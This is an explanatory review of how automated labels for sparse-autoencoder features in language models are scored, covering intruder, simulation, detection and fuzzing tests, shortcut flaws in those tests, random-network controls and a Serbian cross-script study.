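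The context availability account fits these features better. Activating examples are contexts, so it predicts that they will make an abstract label easier to understand whether or not the reader forms a mental image. Dual coding theory also predicts that examples will help, so an experiment showing that they do would not distinguish the two accounts. Neither account predicts anything about the language models that now read labels in place of people in many tests.

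### The appeal of a name

A reader who has only the label may not notice that anything is missing. In Molière's *Le Malade imaginaire*, a doctor asks a medical student why opium makes people sleep. The student answers that it contains a "dormitive virtue", and the chorus applauds. *The explanatory effect of a label* (Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) tested whether people find such answers satisfying.

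In their first experiment, 160 American adults each read about one person's odd behaviour. In one story, Randy took an expensive painting from his office because a colleague jokingly told him to. Half the participants read that he had a tendency to imitate people and obey commands. The other half read that he had "Depathapy, a tendency to" do those things. The researchers had made up the name, and it added no information about Randy. Yet participants who read the name rated their satisfaction with the explanation at 4.40 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.40 for those who didn't.

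People who saw the name also thought it more likely that someone else with Depathapy would act the same way, blamed the person in the story less, and were more inclined to believe that everyone with the tendency shared a single cause. To find out which inference mattered, Giffin and colleagues changed the wording. The name still helped when both groups read about "a condition that is defined by" the tendency (4.39 against 3.58), but it made no significant difference when both read about "a condition that causes" the tendency. The researchers concluded that people take a name as a sign of a hidden cause, so it adds little once the text has mentioned one.

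If the paper's statistical tests are right, the name gave no advantage in that last experiment. The tests imply an average of about 4.3 without the name, compared with the published average of 4.08 with it. However, the published average without the name is 3.74, which would suggest that some of the effect remained.

*The Explanatory Effect of a Label* (2022), a replication with 314 Russian participants, also found that the name made the explanation more satisfying. But this time people who had read the name were no more likely to believe in a common cause, which doesn't fit well with Giffin and colleagues' account. The Russian team thinks the name works by suggesting a familiar category, in this case illness. When 133 other students recalled the stories a week later, those who had read the name tended to forget it and write "disease" or "kleptomania" instead.

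Babak Hemmatian and Steven Sloman (2018) also found that people preferred explanations with a label in common use, even when the label only named the thing it was meant to explain. Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman (2020), in *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?*, found the same preference among mental health professionals, although they tended to rate every uninformative explanation as unsatisfactory. Common use even led people to believe that a disorder had a causal basis after the researchers had told them it had none.

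In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) report nine experiments with 6,698 people. One circular explanation was that crushed candy gives off light because crushing it can result in light. Adding jargon such as "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves" to circular explanations raised the average satisfaction rating from 2.81 to 3.49, but did not make them easier to understand. Invented terms such as "dryholysis" also raised satisfaction. Participants seemed to assume that the jargon filled the gap in the explanation, and jargon did not raise satisfaction when the explanation was already complete. When people then tried to explain the phenomenon themselves, their satisfaction with the jargon version fell by about 0.4 points.

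None of these experiments involved neural networks, but feature labels could have the same effect. Suppose a model writes about a lasting peace, and an analyst explains this by saying that the "lasting, enduring, eternal states" feature was active. If a labelling model chose those words because the feature fires on passages about lasting things, the analyst has said little more than that the feature fires on passages like this one. Readers may still feel that they have learned why the model wrote what it did.

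A feature's activations have a common source, because the encoder computes all of them with the same weights, but this is also true of the many features whose top examples have no coherent pattern.

### Names as an aid to learning

Names may also help people learn. In 2007 Gary Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland asked students to imagine exploring a planet and work out which of 16 aliens to approach and which to avoid. The two kinds differed slightly in the shape of their heads and bases. After each choice, students heard a bell or a buzzer indicating whether they were correct. Some students then also saw or heard a nonsense name, "leebish" or "grecious", which gave them no further information. They learned faster than students who got no name. Showing students where each alien lived, by moving it up or down, did not help.

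Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. Kaicher (2025), in *Replication of ‘Language is not Just for Talking’*, ran the experiment online with 76 adults and found no sign that names sped up learning. Compared with people who got no name, those who heard the names scored about 5 percentage points higher and those who read them about 4 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Kaicher suspects that the online setting mattered, since people did worse overall than the original students. The analysis also treated each person's nine scores, one for each block of trials, as if they came from nine different people, which makes a difference in learning speed harder to detect.

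In *The special role of verbal labels in concept formation*, Werner, Braun and colleagues used two kinds of fish instead of aliens. People who got nonsense names for the fish did better during training than people who got none, but in a later test without names or feedback the advantage was only a tendency. *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* offers one reason why results might vary. In its computational model, a name leads learners to expect a certain kind of category, which speeds up learning if the expectation is right and slows it down if it is wrong.

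Even if the benefit is real, the people who showed it had seen every example many times and learned after each choice whether they were right. The names were also nonsense words, with no ordinary meaning to mislead anyone. Someone who reads only a feature label has no examples or feedback, and the label is an English phrase whose associations could mislead them.

### Scoring a feature with no label

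In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) measure a feature's interpretability by what people can do with examples alone. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell texts that activate it from texts that don't, whether or not anyone can put the difference into words.

Their main test is intruder detection, in which a reader gets five texts of 32 tokens each and has to pick out the one that doesn't activate the feature. The other four do, and their active tokens are in brackets. The intruder activates other features and has brackets around randomly chosen tokens. It would be easy to spot if four of the texts contained phrases like "2000 kg of steel" and "10 tons of wheat" and the fifth was about walking a dog.

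Paulo and Belrose did the human part themselves, on 105 SAE features from the small language model SmolLM2. They found the intruder 64% of the time, where guessing would give 20%, and 78% of the time when the four texts came from the feature's strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. So for many features a person can do the task without a label. But Paulo and Belrose build tools for labelling features, so other readers might do worse.

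Language models and people largely found the same features easy. Across features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated at 0.83 with the human scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On a subset of 40 features, the two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. These subset figures are rough because each feature had only three to five questions. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time.

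The second test is cheaper. An embedding model, which is a network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, processes a new text $q$ along with $N$ texts that activate the feature and $N$ that do not. In slightly simplified form, the score of the new text is

$$s(q) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(q, e_i^{+}) - \sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(q, e_i^{-})\right)$$

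Here $e_i^{+}$ are the activating texts and $e_i^{-}$ the others, and $\cos$ measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A new text with an average similarity of 0.7 to the activating texts and 0.4 to the others scores 0.3. A feature does well if new activating texts tend to score higher than new non-activating ones.

This measure had a correlation of 0.78 with the human intruder scores when Paulo and Belrose gave the embedding model extra training, and 0.42 without it. They chose the features for that training using scores from two label-based tests, so the method is not entirely independent of labels.

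In detection, a language model uses the label to judge whether a text activates the feature anywhere. In fuzzing, it uses the label to judge whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Detection scores correlated at only 0.48 with the human intruder scores, but fuzzing scores correlated at 0.77, about the same as a language model doing the intruder task itself. The fuzzing correlation fits two explanations. The labels may capture most of what people see in the examples, or fuzzing may be easier when the examples are very alike, so that even a mediocre label is good enough.

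Examples also show how strongly the feature responds, which a short label usually leaves out. In a variant of the intruder test, all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different part of its activation range. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a very weak activation among four very strong ones 51% of the time. It picked out a very strong activation among four very weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is below the 20% expected from guessing. For at least some features, weak and strong activations look different, and a label like "units of measurement" doesn't describe the difference.

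### What the label adds to the examples

These tests cannot show how much a reader gains from having a label in addition to examples, because no one was given a label in the intruder test. To compare them directly, researchers could give some people the label, others the examples, and others both, then ask everyone about the same new texts.

People taking the intruder test can still think in words. Someone who sees "2 g", "60 mg" and "40 tons" will think of "units of measurement" almost at once. People who do well without a written label may be making up their own. Where they can do that easily, a supplied label saves them a little time and gives them a term to search for.

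A label could add more when the examples leave a question open. Four texts about grams and tons don't show whether the feature also fires on hours or prices. A reader with the label "units of measurement" would expect it to fire on hours and probably not on prices. The labelling model may have had dozens of examples, so those expectations could well be more accurate than any the reader would form from four. But if they are wrong, the reader would have been better off with the four texts alone.

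## Does a label predict when its feature fires?

To test whether a label such as "units of measurement" predicts when its feature fires, researchers give the label and a set of new texts to a reader, called the scorer. They ask the scorer to predict where the feature fires and compare the answers with the feature's recorded activity. The scorer is nearly always a language model, because paying people to check millions of labels would cost too much.

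### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues introduced the simulation score in 2023, together with automated labelling. The scorer gets the label and a text, and predicts how active the feature is on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the actual activity:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

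Here $a_t$ is the feature's activity on token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ is the prediction, and a bar means the average over all tokens in the test. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the activity score about 0.

In a hypothetical example, feature 14949 is active only on the last word of "lasting peace may take forever", with an activity of 10. A scorer given the directory's label, "lasting, enduring, eternal states", might predict 8, 4, 0, 0 and 8 for the five words. The average activity is 2 and the average prediction is 4, so the top of the fraction is (−2 × 4) + (−2 × 0) + (−2 × −4) + (−2 × −4) + (8 × 4) = 40. The bottom is √80 × √64, or about 71.6, which gives a score of 0.56. A scorer given the label "forever" might predict 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8. Those predictions score 1 even though 8 is too low, because correlation ignores scale.

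Paulo and colleagues added two scores, detection and fuzzing, which take less compute and need only yes-or-no answers. They reasoned that because an SAE feature is at zero most of the time, whether it is active accounts for most of the variation in its activity.

Suppose a feature's label is about American football positions, especially the tight end. In detection, a scorer uses the label to judge whether a text activates the feature anywhere. The correct answer is yes for a sentence about the Patriots' tight end and no for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature, so the correct answer is no for a sentence about football coaches if the marked word is "about". Detection is easier because the scorer can often answer correctly just by recognizing that a text is about football.

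Researchers often grade the answers by balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating items accepted}}{\text{all activating items}} + \frac{\text{other items rejected}}{\text{all other items}}\right)$$

A typical fuzzing test on Neuronpedia has 20 activating items and 5 others. A scorer that accepts every item gets 80% of them right, but its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, the same as guessing. A scorer that accepts 18 of the 20 activating items and rejects 3 of the 5 others has a balanced accuracy of (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75.

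### The first results

The first scores were low. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found an average simulation score of 0.160 for 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons that GPT-4 had labelled in 2023. A correlation of that size means the predictions account for less than 3% of the variation in a neuron's activity.

Paulo and colleagues found that labels for SAE features scored significantly higher than labels for neurons, which scored only slightly higher than labels for an SAE with random weights. One SAE label, "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence", scored 0.95 in detection and 0.88 in fuzzing. Another, which began "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", scored 0.68 and 0.56. That label covers most nouns, so it is not surprising that the scorer did little better than guessing.

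The three scores measure somewhat different things. Across about 600 scored features, the ranking by simulation score correlated at 0.70 with the ranking by fuzzing but only at 0.44 with the ranking by detection. The scores also depend on which examples are tested. Labels written from a feature's strongest examples tend to miss the weaker cases, and a test that uses only strong examples would not reveal this.

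### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

A label can cover too little or too much, and some scores detect only one of these errors. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that fires on pets. In a test with six pictures, it fires on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

| Label | Share of firing pictures that fit the label (recall) | Share of fitting pictures that fire (precision) | Overlap divided by total |
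|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" all have perfect precision. Only "pet" gets a perfect score in the last column, which uses the measure Bau and colleagues applied to image regions. Checking a label against a feature's strongest examples, as people do when they look through a directory page, measures only recall, so "animal" would look perfect.

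Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of the scores. They started with a list of the inputs that fit a unit's correct label. In the missing labels test, they removed about half of those inputs at random. In the extra labels test, they doubled the list by adding random inputs that did not fit the label. A sound score should fall in both cases. They tried 18 scores on units from image and language models, and counted a score as passing if it fell for more than 90% of the units.

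Only five measures clearly passed, including correlation and the overlap measure. Balanced accuracy failed the extra labels test because its score fell for just 54% of the units. The problem arises with features that rarely fire. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 texts out of a million, and a label fits those 1,000 and another 1,000. Half of the texts the label fits don't activate the feature. But the label still excludes 99.9% of all the texts that don't activate it, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995.

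Correlation passed only when the test used a random sample of inputs. To save money, Bills and colleagues had mixed each neuron's strongest texts with random ones, and on such a mixed sample correlation failed the extra labels test too. In another check, on units whose function was already known, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, correlation scored 0.88 at telling right labels from wrong ones with the random sample but 0.66 with the mixed one, where 1 is perfect. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in labels with very high simulation scores.

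### Four measures in place of one

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures to try to determine how wrong a label is and what is wrong with it.

The first, clarity, asks whether someone could use the label to produce texts that activate the feature. A language model writes texts to fit the label, and the measure compares the feature's activity on them with its activity on random real texts:

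$$G = \left|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|$$

$P(a_c > a_n)$ is the share of pairs in which the written text activates the feature more than the random one. If this happens in 90% of the pairs, clarity is 0.8. The published formula counts a tie as a failure. Taken literally, it would give a label a perfect score if neither its texts nor the random ones ever activated the feature, so the software presumably treats ties differently.

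The second measure, responsiveness, applies the same formula to real texts. A language model rates how clearly each text expresses the labelled concept, and the measure excludes borderline cases. The third, purity, uses the same rated texts, ordered from the strongest feature activity to the weakest. For each text that expresses the concept, it calculates the share of texts up to and including that one that express it, then averages those shares. If the first and third of three texts express the concept and the second doesn't, purity is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or about 0.83. The fourth measure, faithfulness, measures how changing the feature's activity affects the model's output, so it doesn't test whether the label predicts when the feature fires.

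One of the team's examples is a feature labelled "belt" that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "with two wins under their belt". Real texts that strongly activate the feature contain the word, so responsiveness and purity are high. But most texts that a language model writes about belts don't activate it, so clarity is low. A reader who had only the label would wrongly expect those texts to activate the feature. Another feature responds strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words, so its purity is low.

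Puri and colleagues scored Neuronpedia's labels for 1,000 random features from each of two dictionaries for the model Gemma 2 2B. The labels averaged 0.43 for clarity, 0.67 for responsiveness and 0.60 for purity in the smaller dictionary (about 16,000 features), and 0.29, 0.64 and 0.56 in the larger one (about 65,000). They suspect that a larger dictionary divides concepts more finely, which makes it harder for the labelling model to describe them precisely enough. Their own labels scored higher on all three measures, with a clarity of 0.57 for the smaller dictionary, so the labelling procedure was partly responsible for the low scores.

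They also found that a good simulation score was a poor guide to the other measures. Among labelled neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the 10% with the best simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the others, and worse purity.

### How the test items give away the answer

All of these scores depend on the assumption that the scorer needs the label to do well. In a preprint dated December 1, 2026, Chen tested this with simple rules that use neither the label nor the words of the text. These explanation-free rules use only facts about how a program built each test item, such as how many tokens it marked and where.

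Chen took 1,001 fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features from an SAE for the small model GPT-2. The scorer in nearly all the tests was Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. Given the label and the text, these models reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.838, while a rule that only counted the marks reached 0.969.

It works because the program marks the two kinds of item differently. In a text that activates the feature, it marks the tokens whose activity is at least 30% of the peak. In a text that doesn't, no tokens are active, so it marks a fixed number at random. This number is the average count of active tokens in the activating texts, rounded up. The average includes weakly active tokens, which fall below the 30% line and so aren't marked in the activating texts. The non-activating items therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

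For each feature, all non-activating items have the same number of marks. Chen gives the rule that number, and the rule classifies items with exactly that many marks as non-activating and all others as activating. In one test of feature 24047, the 20 activating items had one mark each and the 5 others had two, so the rule classified all 25 correctly.

The comparison is a little unfair because the language models were not given the number. Chen also tried a rule that works it out from the items, on the assumption that the largest number of marks in the test belongs to the non-activating ones. This rule scored 0.905, but Chen had found it after looking at the data, so he registered a prediction and tested it on 500 new features. There it scored 0.902, and the language models scored 0.844. On 27 tests for Gemma 2 2B, the rule that was given the number scored 0.981 and the language models scored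 0.794. There were too few tests to say whether the rule that works out the number also beat them.

The position of the marks also reveals the answer. Neuronpedia's examples for GPT-2 are 17 tokens long and centred on the peak activation, so the ninth token is the strongest in 91% of the activating examples. A rule that accepts an item whenever the ninth token is marked scores 0.979. In a simulation test on the same kind of examples, predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for all the others gives a correlation of 0.732, which is higher than most labels score.

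Other tests have similar flaws. EleutherAI's current software puts a mark at the same position in every non-activating item but in only 4% of the activating ones, so a rule that checks that position scores 0.978. In OpenAI's 2023 data, each neuron's five strongest texts come first in the file. Predicting 1 for every token in those five texts and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.227, higher than GPT-4's 0.160. GPT-4 cannot have used this shortcut because it never saw the order of the file, but the comparison shows how weak its predictions were.

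One weakness of Chen's analysis is that he had to reconstruct the marks from the published code, because Neuronpedia stored the scorers' answers but not the marks. The reconstruction is probably right, because the same code reproduces the stored order of the items in all 2,030 tests he checked. But nobody outside Neuronpedia knows exactly which version of the code it ran.

### What labels contribute without the shortcuts

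The language models did not necessarily use the shortcut in the test. Gemini may have used it to some extent, since it accepted activating items 24 percentage points less often when the central token had no mark. For Llama, the difference was about 4 points and could be chance. Neither model seems to have counted marks. Chen then rebuilt the items so that both kinds had the same pattern of marks. The two rules' scores fell to about 0.5, as they should, but Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001.

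So Llama was getting its answers from the text, perhaps with help from the label. Researchers can measure how much the label helps by shuffling the labels, so that the scorer gets another feature's label. If the score stays the same, the correct label wasn't helping.

Chen ran this control in a simulation test with better text samples. He took 49 features of the GPT-2 SAE and cut stretches of up to 64 tokens from ordinary web text. Half contained an activation of the feature at a random position, and the other half were random stretches of text. Position no longer predicted activity, with a correlation of 0.003. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Its predictions had an average correlation with the features' activity of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The right label predicted activity better than the shuffled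 one for 46 of the 49 features.

This is good evidence that labels carry information about when features fire. But they are far from complete descriptions, since a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in activity. Some of the shortfall comes from the scorer. With the same labels and texts, the open model Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.194, compared with 0.019 for shuffled labels. A score therefore depends on both the label and the scorer, and a better scorer might predict activity more accurately from the same label.

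Chen does not conclude that published comparisons between features are wrong. A flaw that raises every score by the same amount leaves the order unchanged, and Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on Neuronpedia's examples and on ordinary text (correlation 0.73). Chen's registered test found no sign that the flaw had changed the order. To check whether the test could detect such a problem, he added a shortcut to some features' items, and the test detected nothing in any of the 200 trials for each proportion of features he tried. But the shortcut had hardly changed the ranking, so there may have been nothing to detect, and how well the test would detect a real problem is still unknown.

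He also rescored two Gemma dictionaries for which Paulo and colleagues had published fuzzing scores of 0.76 and 0.73. Removing the shortcut changed the gap between them by only 0.004. With or without the shortcut, his scorer ranked the dictionaries in the opposite order from the published scores, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The published gap of 0.03 may also be too small to mean much.

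Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a label only if it beats the best rule that doesn't use the label, on the same items, and a shuffled label's score does not. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing scores for GPT-2 fail the first condition, though many of the labels may be good.

### Random networks and random directions

A label could pass that standard and still describe a feature of no interest. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

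The random and trained versions had similar scores over a wide range of model sizes, and their scores overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion weights. In the smallest models, the random versions did worse. The fuzzing test itself was working, since scores fell almost to chance in a control where the researchers gave every occurrence of a token, such as "papers", a new random input.

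The labels explain most of this. In one random network, a feature fired on the word "papers" in all its top examples, and its label accurately described how people use that word. A random network still turns the same token into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a direction for it and a labelling model can name it. In another network, where all the weights were random except the tables of token vectors, a feature fired on "small" in all its top examples, and its label began "Adjectives describing size". That label overstates what the feature tracks, just as "lasting, enduring, eternal states" does for a feature that tracks the word "forever". The layers between those tables had no training on language from which to learn a concept of size.

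Heap and colleagues found that in trained models, features in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, while in random models they still mostly fired on one or a few. Only the trained models had features that both fired on many different tokens and had high-scoring labels. The average fuzzing score doesn't reflect this difference, because a label that predicts a single word can score as high as one that predicts an idea people express in many ways. The researchers do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

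Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained model, Gemma 2 2B, and introduced randomness into the SAE. In one version, training could move each decoder direction no more than about 37 degrees from its random starting point. Labels for 200 of these features had an average detection accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

It isn't surprising that the labels still did well in this version, because a detection test measures only whether a label predicts when a feature fires, and the encoder, which determines that, was free to learn. Korznikov and colleagues also tried the reverse, using a random encoder in which training could change only the level at which each feature starts to fire. Only about 30% of those features had labels with an accuracy above 0.7, so random firing patterns seem to have lowered the scores much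 more than random directions did.

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) supports this. Shen wanted named features that could help predict whether a clinical trial would finish, and compared three kinds of unit in Llama 3.1 8B: SAE features, neurons, and untrained random directions. One language model named each unit. A second saw only the name and tried to identify the passages on which the unit was active. Shen accepted a name if the correlation between these yes-or-no answers and the correct ones was at least 0.7.

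| Names that passed | SAE features | Neurons | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating passages only | 46% | 25% | 20% |
| Weakly activating passages as well | 25% | 7% | 4% |

SAE features did best. They passed almost twice as often as neurons on strongly activating passages, and more than three times as often when the test also included weakly activating ones. They also matched experts' annotations more closely. Doctors and other specialists had annotated 167 attributes in the trials' entry criteria, such as pregnancy or allergy. For 58 of these attributes, Shen found a single SAE feature that detected the attribute reasonably well, compared with 19 for random directions and 5 for neurons.

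These percentages are for units that a statistical model selected as useful for predicting trial outcomes. Only 16% of the names passed across all 11,082 SAE features that Shen's procedure named. The study also covers only one dictionary and one kind of medical text, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

The three studies are more consistent than their titles suggest. Shen's random directions were untrained, and few of them had a good name. Heap and colleagues also used untrained networks, but they trained SAEs on them, and the labels for the SAE features scored well. Training an SAE apparently produces units with regular, describable firing patterns even when the underlying network has learned nothing. A good label score is therefore evidence that the SAE found a regular pattern, which could come from the trained network or from the text alone.

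### What a high score certifies

If a label scores high on new texts, beats every explanation-free rule, and does much better than a shuffled label, then a particular scorer can use its words to distinguish texts that activate the feature from the other texts in the test. This partly meets the requirement that a reader be able to recognise new instances.

The size of that part depends on the other texts, which are usually random. Random passages rarely mention anything lasting or eternal, so for feature 14949, a scorer with the label "lasting, enduring, eternal states" could accept every passage that contains "forever" and reject nearly all the rest. It would get almost the same score as a scorer with the label "forever". Only passages with words like "permanent" and "enduring" could show which label was right, and few would turn up by chance.

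Even a label with a high score can predict poorly on ordinary text. If a feature fires on one text in a thousand, a million texts would include about 1,000 that activate it. A scorer with a balanced accuracy of 0.95 might correctly accept 950 of those but wrongly accept about 50,000 others, so fewer than 2% of the texts it accepted would activate the feature.

None of this matters much to someone who only wants to find the feature in a directory. A high score is therefore good evidence that a label works as an index, but weaker evidence that it can replace the examples.

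## Does the labelled concept hold on inputs the labeller never saw?

A labelling model usually works from a few dozen examples at most, and many concepts can fit a set that small. For example, Neuronpedia's label for one feature of the model Qwen3 4B begins "English negative contractions using 'n't'". Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the feature on new sentences in *SAGE* and found that it fires on "can't" but stays at zero on "won't" and "don't". The label is too broad, though it would fit any set of examples full of "can't".

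A label is too wide if it covers some inputs on which the feature doesn't fire, and too narrow if it leaves out some on which the feature does. For a neuron that fires on pets, "animal" is too wide and "dog" is too narrow. One label can have both faults, and someone who looks only at the feature's strongest examples can miss both.

### One neuron, three patterns

A label can also depend on which text the labeller sees. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took sentences from several sources and looked at which ones most activated a given neuron in Google's language model BERT. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, such as 15 September 1940. In the top sentences from novels, characters took things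 out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who saw only the Quora questions could have written a confident label about songs.

Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was random or contained the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 14% of the random ones. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. But randomly chosen directions yielded patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82% of their sets.

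A label that fits one dataset can fail on another partly because each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and sentences close together in that space tend to be alike. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to have something in common, whether or not the direction represents a concept. In another dataset, different sentences will be furthest along the same direction, and they will have something else in common.

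The sample was small, and the problem may be less severe for SAE features, which are meant to be more uniform than BERT's neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues advised researchers to test every interpretation on several datasets, which is just as practical for SAE features.

### The same sentences in Serbian

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested SAE labels by changing the language of a text while keeping its meaning. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic. A program can convert one alphabet into the other by fixed rules, so the two versions have the same words in the same order.

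Karne took 300 English sentences from news, educational and travel texts, with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote paraphrases, and native speakers checked and corrected them. Karne also paired each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length. Karne then ran all the texts through Gemma 3 27B and used SAEs with 16,384 features per layer to record which features were active on the last token of each text.

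The first question was whether the features themselves carry over between languages. For two texts $s$ and $s'$, Karne measured the overlap between their sets of active features, $F(s)$ and $F(s')$:

$$J(s, s') = \frac{|F(s) \cap F(s')|}{|F(s) \cup F(s')|}$$

The overlap between two texts is the number of features active on both divided by the number active on at least one. At layer 31, an average text activated about 22 features. Two such texts with 12 features in common have an overlap of 12/32, or about 0.38, and two with 5 in common have an overlap of 5/39, or about 0.13. These values are close to the averages Karne found across all layers, which were 0.39 for an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and 0.13 for an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. When only the alphabet of a Serbian text changed, the overlap was 0.73. Texts with the same meaning therefore share a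 good number of active features across languages, so a label that names a topic is not absurd.

To test the labels, Karne selected feature-sentence pairs in which the feature fired on both the English original and its Russian paraphrase. The two texts differ in wording, language and alphabet, so a feature that fires on both probably responds to the content. Karne took the features' labels for four layers from Neuronpedia, with Claude Sonnet as the main labelling model and Gemini Flash Lite as a check. Another language model sorted the labels, and Karne dropped those about spelling, formatting or a particular language (a third of Claude's), leaving labels such as "political leaders", "mice" and "musical instruments".

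A label like "mice" implies that the feature will fire on a sentence about mice in any language. The miss rate measures how often the feature fails to do so:

$$\text{MR}(c) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(i,s) \in P} \mathbf{1}\left[\, i \notin F(s_c) \,\right]$$

$P$ is the set of selected pairs, and $s_c$ is version $c$ of sentence $s$, such as the one in Serbian Cyrillic. The term in the sum is 1 if feature $i$ is inactive on that version and 0 otherwise. At layer 53, for example, the feature was inactive on the Cyrillic version in about 480 of the 1,392 pairs, a miss rate of 34.6%.

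| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian (Latin) | Serbian (Cyrillic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average miss rate for the two Serbian versions was 30.1%, about four times the English rate, and the Cyrillic rate was 1.35 times the Latin one. The difference between the alphabets can't come from meaning. Karne suspects it comes from the training data. English accounts for 40 to 45% of pages in a large public collection of web text, Russian for 6 to 7%, and Serbian for less than 0.3%. Serbian is also more common in Latin than in Cyrillic.

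Karne warns that the gaps between languages are upper bounds. The English paraphrase and the Russian original are rewordings of the texts Karne used to select the features, so the features were especially likely to fire on them. Neither Serbian version had that advantage, so the comparison between the two alphabets is fair. The test also covers only the last token, so a feature counts as a miss even if it fired earlier in the Serbian sentence. Most features did fire, and a 30% miss rate still shows a strong connection between the feature and the content, since the miss rate on unrelated sentences at layer 53 was about 95%.

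The miss rates were similar with either labelling model, and also when Karne put back the features whose labels weren't about content. This suggests the problem lies mainly in the features. Any label that named the topic and left out the language would lead to the same wrong prediction, however well the labelling model had read its examples.

Karne also checked 60 of the misses by hand. The label described the feature's top examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. In the other 42%, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions even though the concept was absent, so the label was wrong about those versions. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic.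 Only the Cyrillic result fits the label. The miss rate therefore includes cases where the concept was absent as well as cases where the feature failed to fire on it, and so overstates how often features miss their labelled concepts. The English miss rate is probably overstated too, so correcting for this may not change the ratio between the languages much.

### Silence on near copies

When a feature does not activate on an input that its label covers, either the label is too broad or the feature is unreliable. To separate these cases, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without using labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 examples that activate a feature and had it write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. If the examples are about watermelons and the feature activates on seven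 of the ten new texts about watermelons, its sensitivity is 0.7.

They measured this for 2,061 of the roughly one million features in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they did not activate on at least half of the new texts. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

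To check whether the new texts were just bad imitations, annotators compared 62 that had failed to activate their feature with the feature's real examples, without knowing which texts were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the feature. Rewording the label may not help much for features like these, because a correct label would have to mention a difference that careful readers could not see.

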